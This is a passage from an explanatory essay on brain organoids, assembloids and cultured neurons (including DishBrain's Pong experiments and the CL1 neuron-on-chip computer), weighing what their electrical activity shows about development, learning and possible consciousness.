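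The team used drugs to find out what produced this pattern. Blocking the receptors for glutamate, the main chemical with which neurons excite one another, stopped the bursts. Blocking the receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory chemical, removed the later peaks but not the bursts themselves, so the rhythm depended on inhibition as well as excitation.

The brains of premature babies also alternate between silence and bursts of activity. To compare them with organoids, Trujillo and colleagues used a public dataset from 39 babies, recorded between 24 and 38 weeks after the mother's last period. Of the 23 measurements the dataset included for each EEG (a recording of electrical activity from the scalp), the team kept 12, most of which concern the timing of bursts. They dropped the others either because organoids have no equivalent (synchrony between two hemispheres, for example) or because the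 skull distorts them.

They then trained a regression model to estimate a baby's age from the 12 measurements. The model did not classify recordings as coming from a baby or an organoid. They trained it only on data from the babies and fixed its settings before applying it to the organoids. The estimates were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks. After that, the average estimate followed the organoids' real age much more closely, although individual estimates still varied a lot.

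Two measurements matched especially well between babies and organoids. The number of bursts per hour rose with age in both, and the longest silences between bursts were similar. Typical burst length differed in both its value and how it changed.

This is decent evidence that part of early brain development can keep to its usual timing without a body, but not that the organoids shared a mental state with the babies. The model estimated age, mostly from the timing of bursts, and nobody trained it to tell conscious brains from unconscious ones. It could give passable ages for organoids whose bursts changed at the right rate, whatever their mental state.

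It is also unclear whether babies are conscious at that age, and Croxford and Bayne point out that we have no reason to think this pattern is directly involved in consciousness. It may just be activity that a brain needs in order to develop. Healthy adults, the people we can be surest are conscious, do not have the bursts. Trujillo and colleagues do not claim that their organoids are functionally equivalent to a whole cortex, which is about a million times larger.

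### Neurons that fire in order

Trujillo's electrodes were too far apart to pick out single neurons. The arrays in a later experiment had 26,400 recording sites. Researchers could use 1,024 of them at a time, which let them see which neuron fired when. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, a January 2025 preprint by van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, describes the method. *Nature Neuroscience* published the final version later that year.

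The organoids again produced bursts lasting several hundred milliseconds. Some neurons, which the team called the backbone, fired at least twice in every burst. They made up an average of 28 per cent of the neurons in eight human organoids, though the share varied widely. Backbone neurons fired in much the same order in each burst over several hours of recording. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the recorded signals while keeping each neuron's overall activity the same, so it did not arise simply because some neurons were more active than others.

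An organoid has never seen, heard or touched anything, so its neurons cannot have learned this order from experience. Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the order comes from an architecture that forms during development. In adult animals, similar sequences take part in navigation and memory, and some exist before the experience they later help to encode.

The university's announcement went further than the finding supports. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), the finding suggests that people start life with a brain that already holds guidance for finding their way around and dealing with their surroundings. A brain could later use a repeating order to represent a place or a memory, but in the organoid it does not yet represent anything. The finding describes the form of early activity and leaves open whether that activity has any content.

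Organoids can produce other patterns once known only from whole brains. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (2022) reports that some organoid neurons fire in step with theta oscillations, slow waves that may help coordinate circuits in a living brain.

### What changes with the arrangement

The control groups in these experiments also contain living neurons, but in a different arrangement, which is roughly what a test of theories of consciousness would need.

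| Pattern | Present in | Absent in |
|---|---|---|
| Several peaks within a burst | Cortical organoids | Neurospheres, which are simpler balls of neurons |
| Timing that changes with age as in premature babies | Cortical organoids | Flat cultures of human stem-cell neurons, and cultures of mouse and human fetal brain cells |
| Neurons firing in a repeated order | Human and mouse organoids, slices of newborn mouse cortex | Flat cultures of mouse cortical neurons |

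The most informative control is the cells from human fetal brains. In culture, their activity did not follow the timetable seen in premature babies, even though they came from real developing brains. Neurons apparently need the right arrangement as well as the right origin to follow that timetable. In the experiment on firing order, mouse organoids had the sequences and flat mouse cultures did not, so a difference between species cannot explain the result. Similarly, Colombi's team found that their regrown cultures responded less to arousal chemicals than slices of cortex do.

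The comparison is still imperfect, because the cells in flat cultures and organoids may differ in type and maturity. Some sophisticated-looking activity also doesn't depend on how the cells are arranged. Van der Molen and colleagues found that organoids, slices and flat cultures could all come close to criticality, a state in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads through the whole network. Some theorists think this state is ideal for computation.

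Researchers can also change the arrangement by fusing organoids. *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization are crucial for the generation of human-specific functional neural networks in cerebral organoids* reports fusing cortical organoids with organoids resembling a deeper region that supplies inhibitory neurons. The fused tissue produced complex oscillations that the cortical organoids alone did not. Trujillo's cortical organoids developed complex rhythms without fusion, but they had grown their own inhibitory neurons, which made up about 15 per cent of the neurons by ten months. In both cases, the mix of cells seems to matter more than the amount of tissue.

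These controls show that arrangement affects electrical activity, but not that it affects experience, because researchers have measured only electrical activity.

### An assembloid of the pain pathway

Assembloids let researchers choose which brain regions to connect. *Recreating the human brain* (2026) describes one that joins cortical organoids to tissue resembling the brain region that contains the thalamus. Its makers checked that the connection worked by using a gene variant that alters activity on the thalamic side. This pairing should interest supporters of several theories, who regard loops between the thalamus and the cortex as necessary for consciousness.

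In 2025 Pașca's group built a longer chain that models the route pain signals take from the body to the brain. It consists of four organoids, with about four million cells in total. The first contains sensory neurons like those that detect injury, and the others resemble the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex.

Earlier models covered less of the route. *Decoding Pain* (2025) describes one in which mouse sensory neurons and mouse spinal neurons grow in separate chambers, connected by fibres. When researchers stimulated the sensory neurons, the spinal neurons became more active. Drugs that block NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, two channels that sensory neurons use to fire, weakened the signal between the two groups of neurons.

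Pașca's group applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, to their assembloid. The sensory neurons responded, and signals travelled along the chain. The four parts were also active in a shared rhythm without any stimulus. People who lack working NaV1.7 channels cannot feel pain. When the team removed this channel from the assembloid, the parts lost their coordination. A mutation that causes extreme pain in people made the parts more synchronised.

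Signals reaching the assembloid's cortical tissue do not show that it is in pain, because signals from an injury also travel up the spinal cord of a patient under general anaesthesia, who feels nothing. When people do feel pain, a larger network is usually active. Croxford and Bayne describe this network as including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex as well as the areas that process touch. The assembloid has no known counterpart of the insula or the cingulate. It also lacks skin, muscles to pull away with, an arousal system, and the pathways a brain uses to turn pain signals up or down.

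But unlike those in an ordinary cortical organoid, the cortical neurons in this tissue receive signals that normally carry information about the outside world. This matters for some of the arguments about consciousness below.

### Age, size and stress

Trujillo's organoids lived for ten months. In work published in 2026, Paola Arlotta's team at Harvard kept human brain organoids alive for five years. Over that time, the cells continued to switch on genes associated with later development. Chemical marks on the DNA, which biologists use to estimate age, also changed in step with the time elapsed.

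Arlotta's team then mixed progenitor cells, which give rise to neurons, from old and young organoids. The young progenitors began by producing the types of neuron that appear first in a developing brain, while the old ones skipped these and produced later types. The cells evidently carry some record of how long they have been growing. This revises the earlier view that organoids stop maturing at around the newborn stage.

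A five-year-old organoid is nothing like the brain of a five-year-old child. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, objects even to the common claim that organoids correspond to a fetal brain at 20 weeks or more. He argues that the way genes control the timing of development makes it very hard to assign a small piece of tissue to a stage. Old cells might therefore be mature in some respects without forming the circuits of a mature brain.

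Brain organoids stay small mostly because they lack a blood supply. Blood vessels and microglia develop from different embryonic layers than neurons do, so an organoid does not normally grow its own, and more of its centre dies as it gets larger. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* says that the largest organoids are about the size of a little fingernail. It gives a typical count of tens of millions of neurons, well above the National Academies' 2021 estimate of 2 to 3 million cells, but still fewer than in an adult mouse.

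Engineers have grown organoids in devices that pump fluid through tiny channels, added microglia, and begun to generate networks of capillaries. *Facing the possibility* therefore treats the present limits as temporary. But in 2026, thirteen years after brain organoids first appeared, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, still listed immaturity, inconsistency and the lack of blood vessels as key limitations.

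Cell stress is a less visible problem. In 2020 Aparna Bhaduri and colleagues compared cells from cortical organoids with cells from the developing human cortex. The organoid cells belonged to the right broad classes, but they showed signs of metabolic stress, and many had not developed into the specific subtypes found in a real cortex. This makes it hard to use organoids to vary only the architecture, because the substrate is not quite the same either.

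The architecture is also hard to control. Kosik notes that organoids fail to reproduce the expanded layer of progenitors that gives humans their thick upper cortex, which contains much of the cortex's intricate local wiring. Trujillo and colleagues found neurons with the chemical markers of upper layers, but the presence of these cells doesn't show that they form the right circuits.

Organoids that grow without guidance have more regions, but according to Croxford and Bayne their cells can turn up in random places. Some regions develop twice and others not at all. Researchers therefore have to choose between simple tissue that is consistent and more complex tissue that varies from one organoid to the next.

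In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says of brain organoids, "Whatever else they are, they aren't brains." He says they are too small and, more importantly, have the wrong architecture. The article compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper.

### The dispute over consciousness

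Greely is surely right that organoids are not brains, but something might be conscious without being a brain, and organoids might become more like brains. Three recent papers discuss these possibilities, and they disagree less about present organoids than their titles suggest.

Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also worked on the firing sequences, argues that organoids are far from conscious and will remain so in the near future, because most theories require a well-organised anatomy that organoids lack. He considers IIT a possible but dubious exception. He expects the question to become serious once organoids have robotic attachments, closed loops or connections to other organs.

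Croxford and Bayne think that organoids with no sensory input or motor output are poor candidates for consciousness, and that growing larger or more mature would not make them better candidates. Their claim explicitly excludes organoids in animals, organoids connected to machines, and assembloids with senses or muscles.

*Facing the possibility* appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, a year after Kosik's article in the same journal. It disputes the confident claim that consciousness will not emerge in organoids, at least for a long time, but does not argue that any present organoid is conscious. Its case covers only organoids with several connected regions, and it grants that a single-region organoid may lack the integration that some theories require. That excludes cortical organoids like Trujillo's, even though the article cites the resemblance between their activity and premature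 babies' EEGs in support of its case.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about what will happen as organoids with several regions mature. The disputed points are whether consciousness requires a history with a body, whether organoids have anything to represent, whether normal development will continue in a dish, and who has the burden of proof.

### Whether consciousness requires a body

Croxford and Bayne argue that only a brain that has had a body, and has sensed and acted in the world, has a real chance of being conscious. Dreamers are not counterexamples, because they have this history. Croxford and Bayne add that every system we know to be conscious has it too, so anyone who thinks consciousness could arise without it needs to explain why. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered text might conceivably be able to read, but in practice only creatures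 with long experience of words can.

They also appeal to how brains develop. Signals from the body's organs help shape the fetal brain, and later activity strengthens some connections and prunes others. People born with cataracts in both eyes never see normally if surgeons remove the cataracts after age ten, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults recover their sight as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later.

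This is good evidence that the brain needs input to develop normal vision. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, because the patients born with cataracts were conscious all along. Their brains also received plenty of other input, so we cannot infer from their cases what would happen to a brain that received none.

Croxford and Bayne also say that, as far as they know, nobody has obtained behaviour suggesting consciousness from a disembodied brain. But a disembodied brain cannot behave, so we should expect no such behaviour whether or not it is conscious.

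*Facing the possibility* replies that networks related to consciousness have already begun to form in organoids without any input, citing markers of prefrontal and occipital tissue. The firing sequences support this reply better, because they show that some useful organisation arises without experience. Still, the article concedes that the markers are scattered and that the tissue lacks the large-scale structure of a brain.

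### Whether organoids represent anything

In their other argument, Croxford and Bayne note that most theories treat conscious states as representations. For example, seeing an apple represents an apple. According to higher-order theories, a conscious state is also represented by another state. If conscious states are representations, only a system that can represent things could be conscious.

Croxford and Bayne argue that activity in an organoid represents something only if the system uses it as a representation. Having the right pattern is not enough, just as seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach is a word only if someone treats it as one. They doubt that an organoid without input could ever learn to use its activity this way. By this standard, they say, a laptop or a self-driving car is a better candidate for consciousness than an organoid.

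One possible reply is that an organoid inherits its representations from ordinary human brains. A region of the human cortex contains a map of the body, so similar tissue in a dish might represent a body even without having one. Croxford and Bayne answer that such maps need signals from the body to mature. They add that a 3D-printed model of the region would have the same layout but represent nothing.

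Kosik describes the organoid as a "computational package" without a body, with a structure ready to encode experience but no experience to encode. He leaves open whether consciousness could exist without content. If it could, having nothing to represent would not rule out consciousness, and an organoid might have some bare form of experience that is not about anything.

The argument also depends on which theory is right. IIT does not require representations, and Croxford and Bayne accept that it allows for conscious organoids. They reply that it also allows for conscious thermostats, so it gives us no reason to single out organoids. This will not persuade someone who already accepts IIT, but it shows that IIT is a poor basis for convincing anyone else about organoid consciousness.

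*Facing the possibility* also appeals to GNWT, on the grounds that coordinated activity already spreads spontaneously through organoids and will probably develop further. This argument is less convincing, because a workspace has to broadcast particular information to systems that can use it, whereas in an organoid's burst most of the neurons just become active together. The most regular bursts in Trujillo's study came from the youngest organoids, which nobody thinks had the most developed workspace.

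### Whether development would continue by itself

The most original argument in *Facing the possibility* is that human brain cells normally give rise to consciousness. Scientists provide nutrients and remove obstacles, but the cells organise themselves according to a genetic programme. In a fetus, the same programme eventually produces a conscious brain. If organoids go on developing the brain's other functions, it seems arbitrary to assume that they will not become conscious.

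The article accuses some sceptics of inconsistency because they promote organoids as faithful models of the developing brain when justifying their research, but deny that organoids could share the brain's most important feature. It adds that organoids already reach the gene activity of a fetal brain at 24 weeks, just before connections form between the thalamus and the cortex. Kosik doubts the premise of this comparison, that organoid tissue can be matched to a stage of development.

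The accusation is partly fair, but a model can be faithful in some respects and not in others. Researchers can study how neurons migrate in an organoid without assuming that it does everything a brain does. The beating of heart tissue is a less helpful precedent than it seems, because a small piece of heart tissue can beat, whereas global theories of consciousness hold that a small piece of brain tissue cannot be conscious.

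The genetic programme has also never produced a conscious human outside a body. If Croxford and Bayne are right that signals from the body help to carry out the programme, a dish without those signals is missing part of the process, and better nutrients will not replace it. *Facing the possibility* says that organoids develop on their own "given the opportunity and optimal conditions". The two sides disagree about whether those conditions include a body.

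### Who has to prove what

Croxford and Bayne put the burden of proof on those who think a brain could be conscious without ever having had a body. *Facing the possibility* puts it on the sceptics, because nobody knows what consciousness requires, the relevant networks may already be forming, and the technical barriers will probably be overcome.

Too little is known about what consciousness requires to predict confidently whether organoids will develop it. If someone says that organoids will not become conscious in the foreseeable future, it is fair to ask how they know. *Facing the possibility* says that consciousness is a natural outcome of an organoid's development, which is hard to support for the same reason.

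Croxford and Bayne are hard to fault for overconfidence, since they say they have not ruled out consciousness in disembodied organoids. Kosik is easier to fault, because he rules it out for the near future as well as the present. His case against consciousness in present organoids is strong, but his forecast depends on how fast engineers overcome the limits he lists, and he acknowledges that they are making rapid progress on many of them.

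The pain-pathway assembloid has several regions and a form of sensory input, so Croxford and Bayne's arguments do not straightforwardly apply to it. It is also closer than a cortical organoid to the tissue that *Facing the possibility* discusses. But it cannot act on anything, so nothing it does changes the signals it receives.

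## DishBrain and the game of Pong

DishBrain has the closed loop that the pain-pathway assembloid lacks, although its neurons grow in a flat layer with no separate regions. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that cultures of human and mouse neurons got better within minutes at moving a paddle to hit the ball in a simulated game of Pong.

The improvement is small, but it holds up against a good set of controls and depends on the feedback the cells receive. Its relevance to consciousness is much less clear, although the paper's title says the neurons "exhibit sentience".

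### The cells and the electrodes

The mouse neurons came from the cortex of embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each array. The human neurons were grown from stem cells that the team had directed to become cortical types, with about a million cells per array. The mouse cultures were firing in synchronised bursts after two weeks, and the human cultures after about ten. For a later experiment on feedback, the team also used a faster method, in which switching on one gene turns stem cells into mostly excitatory neurons.

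Each array has about 26,000 electrodes in 8 square millimetres. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area deliver the stimulation. The software treats four other patches as "motor" regions. Firing in two moves the paddle up, and firing in the other two moves it down.

The experimenters chose these labels in advance and used the same layout for every culture, although the cells had settled on each array at random. Few cultures fire equally in every region, and an uneven one would drive the paddle straight to one edge. The software therefore rescaled each region's activity towards a common target. Even so, very uneven cultures did no better than the controls.

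### One rally

The position of the active electrode represents the ball's height, and the pulse rate represents its distance from the paddle. For example, when the ball is near the far wall and level with the third of the eight stimulating electrodes, that electrode delivers four small pulses per second. The rate rises steadily to 40 per second as the ball approaches the paddle, and if the ball drifts up or down, the pulses shift to a neighbouring electrode.

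The pulses make some neurons fire, and activity spreads through the culture. Every 10 milliseconds the software counts the spikes in the motor regions and moves the paddle in the direction with more activity.

If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together 100 times per second for a tenth of a second. This burst is the same every time, and the rally continues after it. If the paddle misses, the electrodes deliver stronger pulses in random places and at random times for four seconds. They then stop for four seconds before a new ball sets off in a random direction.

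*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports about 69 rallies in an average 20-minute session, or one every 17 seconds. The random pulses and the silence after each miss therefore took up nearly half the session.

### The free energy principle

Engineers often train software to play a game by rewarding it for points, but it is not obvious what would reward a dish of neurons. Kagan and colleagues took their answer from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to the principle, any system that organises itself and stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were trying to keep its inputs unsurprising.

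The surprise of an input with probability *p* is defined here as −log₂ *p* bits. The burst after a hit is always the same, so its probability is 1 and its surprise is zero. After a miss, if each of the eight electrodes is equally likely to deliver the next pulse, *p* is 1/8 and the surprise is 3 bits, plus more from the pulse's random timing.

A system usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its inputs. The principle says that it instead minimises a related quantity, free energy:

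free energy = surprise + error in the system's beliefs about what caused its inputs

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. "Beliefs" here are probabilities that the system's internal state encodes, and they do not require thought.

A system can lower its free energy by revising its beliefs to fit its inputs, or by acting to bring about the inputs its beliefs predict. Revising beliefs does not help much after a miss, because random pulses have no pattern to learn, but the system can still act in ways that lead to fewer misses. The free energy principle therefore predicts that the culture's activity will shift towards patterns that hit the ball, even without a reward.

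*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) illustrates the idea with a simulated agent in a five-by-six-pixel version of Pong. The agent spent 512 time steps learning how the game worked. When it planned its moves to avoid states whose outcomes it could not predict, it appeared to play Pong. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it is weaker evidence about neurons, because the agent plans with a learned model of the game and Kagan's team did not show that the cultures have one.

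### Results and controls

The main experiment had 399 sessions. The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen, mainly by the average number of hits per rally. The last two columns of the table give effect sizes for those fifteen minutes. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between sessions.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, last 15 minutes | Advantage of human neurons | Advantage of mouse neurons |
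|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 | – | – |
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.36 | – |
| Empty arrays containing only nutrient fluid (6 arrays) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Neurons at rest, with no information about the ball (20 cultures) | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Random noise generated by a computer | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

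Only the neurons that received information about the game improved significantly. In the last fifteen minutes, human cultures made about one more hit than empty arrays for every four rallies, and mouse cultures made about one more for every seven.

The human cultures still played Pong poorly. They missed the first ball in 48 per cent of rallies, compared with 53 per cent for empty arrays. Rallies of more than three hits made up 10.6 per cent of the human cultures' total and 9.3 per cent of the empty arrays', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

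The human cultures also began well below the empty arrays, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the early activity was maladaptive or perhaps a form of exploration. But these cultures finished above every control group, which a bad start would not explain.

The empty arrays are an important control because arrays without neurons had seemed to perform well in pilot tests. The team suspected that the software was counting its own stimulation as neurons firing, so they changed it to ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse. After that change the empty arrays did not improve, so stray current is an unlikely explanation for the neurons' results.

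The rest sessions rule out the possibility that spontaneous firing happens to move the paddle well. The computer-generated noise moved the paddle farther than any other group did, but its performance did not improve, so the neurons did not do better just by moving the paddle more. Cultures that missed fewer first balls also tended to have more long rallies, which would be unlikely if they had succeeded by keeping the paddle in one corner.

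The team also tested human kidney cells, which are alive but do not fire. In the later part of the session, neurons scored 45 per cent above their resting baseline, kidney cells 19 per cent and empty arrays 14 per cent. Living tissue alone therefore did not account for the neurons' score. But the kidney cells and empty arrays also beat the baseline, which suggests that some of the neurons' gain had nothing to do with neurons.

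The statistical tests treat every session as independent, although the 239 sessions with neurons playing came from only 20 cultures. The evidence is therefore weaker than the published significance levels suggest. This matters most for the claim that human neurons outperformed mouse neurons, because the difference only just reached significance. The two groups also differed in age and number of cells, and Kagan and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

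The cultures did not clearly retain whatever they learned, and seemed to start again in each session. The team attributes this to using cortical cells, since the cortex is not specialised for long-term memory.

Cultured neurons had responded to feedback before DishBrain. Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* reports that the neuroengineer Steve Potter and colleagues described learning and goal-directed behaviour in rat neurons in 2008, using dishes with dozens of electrodes. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* reviews earlier closed-loop experiments and reports that some changed how the neurons were connected and perhaps shaped their behaviour, but that others were too limited to establish goal-directed learning. DishBrain's advance was mainly to combine a real-time task with far more electrodes and better controls.

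### Changing only the feedback

The next experiment is more interesting for theories of consciousness because the team used the same cell types throughout and changed what happened after hits and misses. They ran 486 sessions over three days under three conditions.

In the stimulus condition, 27 cultures received the usual burst after a hit and random pulses after a miss. In the silent condition, 17 cultures received neither. After a miss, there was a period of silence before a new ball set off in a random direction. In the no-feedback condition, 15 cultures still received information about the ball, but after a miss it bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued.

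In the last fifteen minutes, the stimulus group scored 43 per cent above its resting baseline, the silent group 21 per cent and the no-feedback group 8 per cent. The effect size was 0.85 between stimulus and no feedback, 0.40 between stimulus and silence, and 0.32 between silence and no feedback. Only the stimulus group improved significantly during the session, so information about the ball was not enough for learning.

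Kagan and colleagues argue that this pattern fits the free energy principle, because the cultures improved more when the consequences of a miss were less predictable. Without feedback, a miss had no unpredictable consequences for the neurons to avoid.

The silent condition is harder to explain this way, because silence is about as predictable as an input can be and a system that minimised surprise might seek it out. The team replies that a miss still led to a new ball in a random direction. That may be right, but the result it is meant to explain is not very secure, because the silent group's 21 per cent is hardly more than the 19 per cent for kidney cells in a separate comparison.

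The recordings also only partly support the principle. As a stand-in for surprise, the team measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the neurons' firing. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as predicted. But after adjusting for the number of spikes, the team found that it was even higher after silence, which produced less learning. The team acknowledges that entropy inside the culture does not mirror the entropy of the stimulation, and calls its findings supportive but not conclusive.

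A more ordinary explanation starts from the fact that neurons that fire together tend to strengthen their connections. The rapid burst after a hit may stabilise whichever connections were just active, and the random pulses may disrupt the connections that led to a miss. Kagan's team mentions this as a possible mechanism behind the principle, and The NESS's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) describes the result similarly. If the burst and the pulses have these effects, the neurons could improve without predicting anything.

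Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were responding to predictability or to some other aspect of the signals. The three conditions can't settle this, because the random pulses had twice the voltage of the burst after a hit and lasted forty times as long, and the silent condition removed both the pulses and the burst.

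A better control would be to give each culture the feedback from another culture's game. The stimulation would then have the same statistics but would not depend on what the neurons had just done. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game and longer delays between neural activity and its effects among the experiments still to do.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* describes a test of the principle in rat cortical neurons that could not act on anything. Researchers stimulated the neurons through 32 electrodes, in patterns that depended on two hidden sources. The neurons' responses, their plasticity and the effects of drugs agreed with several of the principle's predictions. These results support the principle's account of perception, but the evidence that neurons act to avoid surprise still comes largely from experiments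 like DishBrain.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The definition does not mention feeling, and the cultures plausibly meet it.

Thirty scientists objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed et al., 2023). They defended the widespread negative reaction among researchers as legitimate and challenged the DishBrain paper's key claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

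Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In the literature on the free energy principle, "surprise" and "belief" have technical meanings that involve no emotion or thought, and the team had used "sentience" similarly. They denied overselling the work or courting controversy, but agreed that ethical debates should not rest on misunderstandings and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

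This defence is reasonable for the body of the paper, which defines "sentience", but it doesn't work for the title, which many more people will read without the definition. In ordinary English, and in most of the ethical literature, "sentient" means able to feel something.

*Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, which the reply cites in its support, also uses a stricter definition of sentience, as the capacity to perceive stimuli and form a feeling that guides the response to them. The paper treats this capacity as a potential for consciousness rather than consciousness itself, but responsiveness alone would still not meet the definition.

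Kagan's definition also seems to cover software. An algorithm that learns Pong from images of the screen responds to its inputs and adapts internally. If that makes it sentient, the word does not distinguish neurons from ordinary computer programs, and we cannot use it to judge whether either has experiences.

There is less disagreement on the substance than the exchange suggests. Kagan himself told Scientific American that the neurons are far from an actual brain and show no signs of consciousness. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work robust and interesting but described the results as "simple" circuit responses. The NESS likewise rejected any suggestion that the network was thinking or feeling.

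Similar arguments about vocabulary have continued as companies, including Kagan's employer Cortical Labs, try to build computers from living neurons. Pașca, referring to start-ups that promote "organoid intelligence", told The New York Times (2025) that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous."

### Criticality

Later papers used the same system to study what happens inside the cultures during play. Kagan co-wrote both papers discussed here, so neither is an independent replication.

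In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) examined whether the game brought cultures closer to criticality. One measure was the branching ratio, the number of neurons active in one time step for each neuron active in the step before. The ratio is 1 at criticality.

At rest, the average ratio was 0.914. With no further input, activity in 100 neurons would shrink to about 41 neurons after ten steps, or half a second. During ordinary play, the ratio was 0.956, which would leave about 64 active.

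| | Rest | Stimulus | Silent | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.914 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Hits per miss | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The cultures without feedback came about as close to criticality as those with the usual feedback, but they did not play significantly better than at rest. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that structured input can push a culture towards criticality, and that criticality is not sufficient for learning. Their three measures of criticality could distinguish play from rest with up to 92 per cent accuracy, but were much worse at predicting how well a culture played. The best predictor, the branching ratio, had a correlation of 0.24 with performance, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

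Other researchers have linked criticality to conscious states in people. If it were a reliable sign of consciousness in any neural tissue, sending a flat culture information about a ball would make the culture a stronger candidate for consciousness, even if its responses had no effect. That is hard to believe, which suggests that criticality is weak evidence of consciousness outside a brain. Van der Molen and colleagues found flat cultures close to criticality without any game, which supports the same conclusion.

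### Comparison with learning algorithms

Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Each algorithm played 70 rallies, roughly as many as a culture plays in a session, and the team repeated the training 150 times from different random starting points. Depending on the version, the algorithms received an image of the game, the positions of the ball and paddle, or just the ball's position in a form resembling the electrode code.

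Over the equivalent of the last fifteen minutes, the human and mouse cultures made more hits per rally than any of the algorithms that received either the image or the ball and paddle positions. The human cultures again began badly, doing worse in their first five minutes than two of the algorithms that received both positions.

The cultures learned more than algorithms did from a small amount of experience, but algorithms can become better players with more training. Software from Google's DeepMind, which was not limited to 70 rallies, mastered Pong years ago.

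The comparison also provides little evidence about whether living neurons have an advantage as a material, because too much else differs, as it does between a human brain and a language model.

The team's analysis of the recordings is more useful for separating these factors because it compares neurons with neurons. During play, activity at different places on the array became more strongly correlated, and the network became less divided into separate groups. Neither change appeared at rest. The game seems to have changed how activity was coordinated across the culture, as well as how often the paddle hit the ball.

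### What the feedback experiment can test

DishBrain is useful as a test system mainly because researchers can change the consequences of neural activity without changing the type of neuron. This makes it most relevant to the free energy principle, which predicts different behaviour under different feedback. But the principle is meant to apply to self-organising systems in general, including many that nobody thinks are conscious, so a successful prediction about learning is not evidence that the neurons have experiences.

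Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory concern connections inside the tissue, which were presumably similar at the start of each condition. The loop between the motor regions and the stimulation runs through an external computer, so supporters of either theory would expect feedback to matter only by changing the connections between the neurons. Feedback matters even less for GNWT and higher-order theories, because none of the conditions gave the cultures a workspace or the ability to represent their own states.

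Feedback matters more to people who think consciousness depends on sensing and acting. Croxford and Bayne's argument against consciousness in disembodied organoids does not cover organoids connected to machines, and DishBrain suggests a way to test tissue with and without such a connection. However, the methods section describes the ball's position as relative to the paddle, while other passages describe it simply as the ball's height. If the relative description is right, moving the paddle changed the neurons' input even in the no-feedback condition, so that condition would have removed the consequences of hits and misses but left part of the loop in place.

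Seth's view would require a different kind of feedback. He thinks feelings come from regulating a body that has to stay alive, but the neurons in DishBrain received the same nutrients however badly they played.

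## Neuron-on-chip computers since DishBrain

DishBrain was a laboratory prototype, but customers can now buy its successor or rent time on it over the internet. Academic laboratories have begun to train organoids as well as flat cultures. Researchers can now vary the signals that living neurons receive much more easily, but their control over the neurons' wiring, which is what most theories of consciousness are about, has improved less. In some of these systems the learning takes place in the software that reads the neurons' activity, and it is easy to mistake this for learning by the neurons themselves.

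### The CL1

Cortical Labs released the CL1, a computer about the size of a shoebox, in March 2025. According to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, human neurons grow across a chip inside it, while a life-support system feeds them, filters out waste and controls the temperature. Cortical Labs says the neurons survive for up to six months.

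The CL1 has 59 inputs, compared with DishBrain's eight, and cuts the system's delay from 5 milliseconds to less than one, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. A unit costs $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30. Remote access costs $300 a week, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*, customers run Python code on an array of CL1s from a browser. They don't need their own laboratory, which makes their work harder to oversee.

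Reported neuron counts per unit differ by a factor of four. TechRadar gives about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for a rack of 20 units that went live in Singapore in August 2026, which is also 800,000 per unit. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives roughly 200,000 per unit for the same rack.

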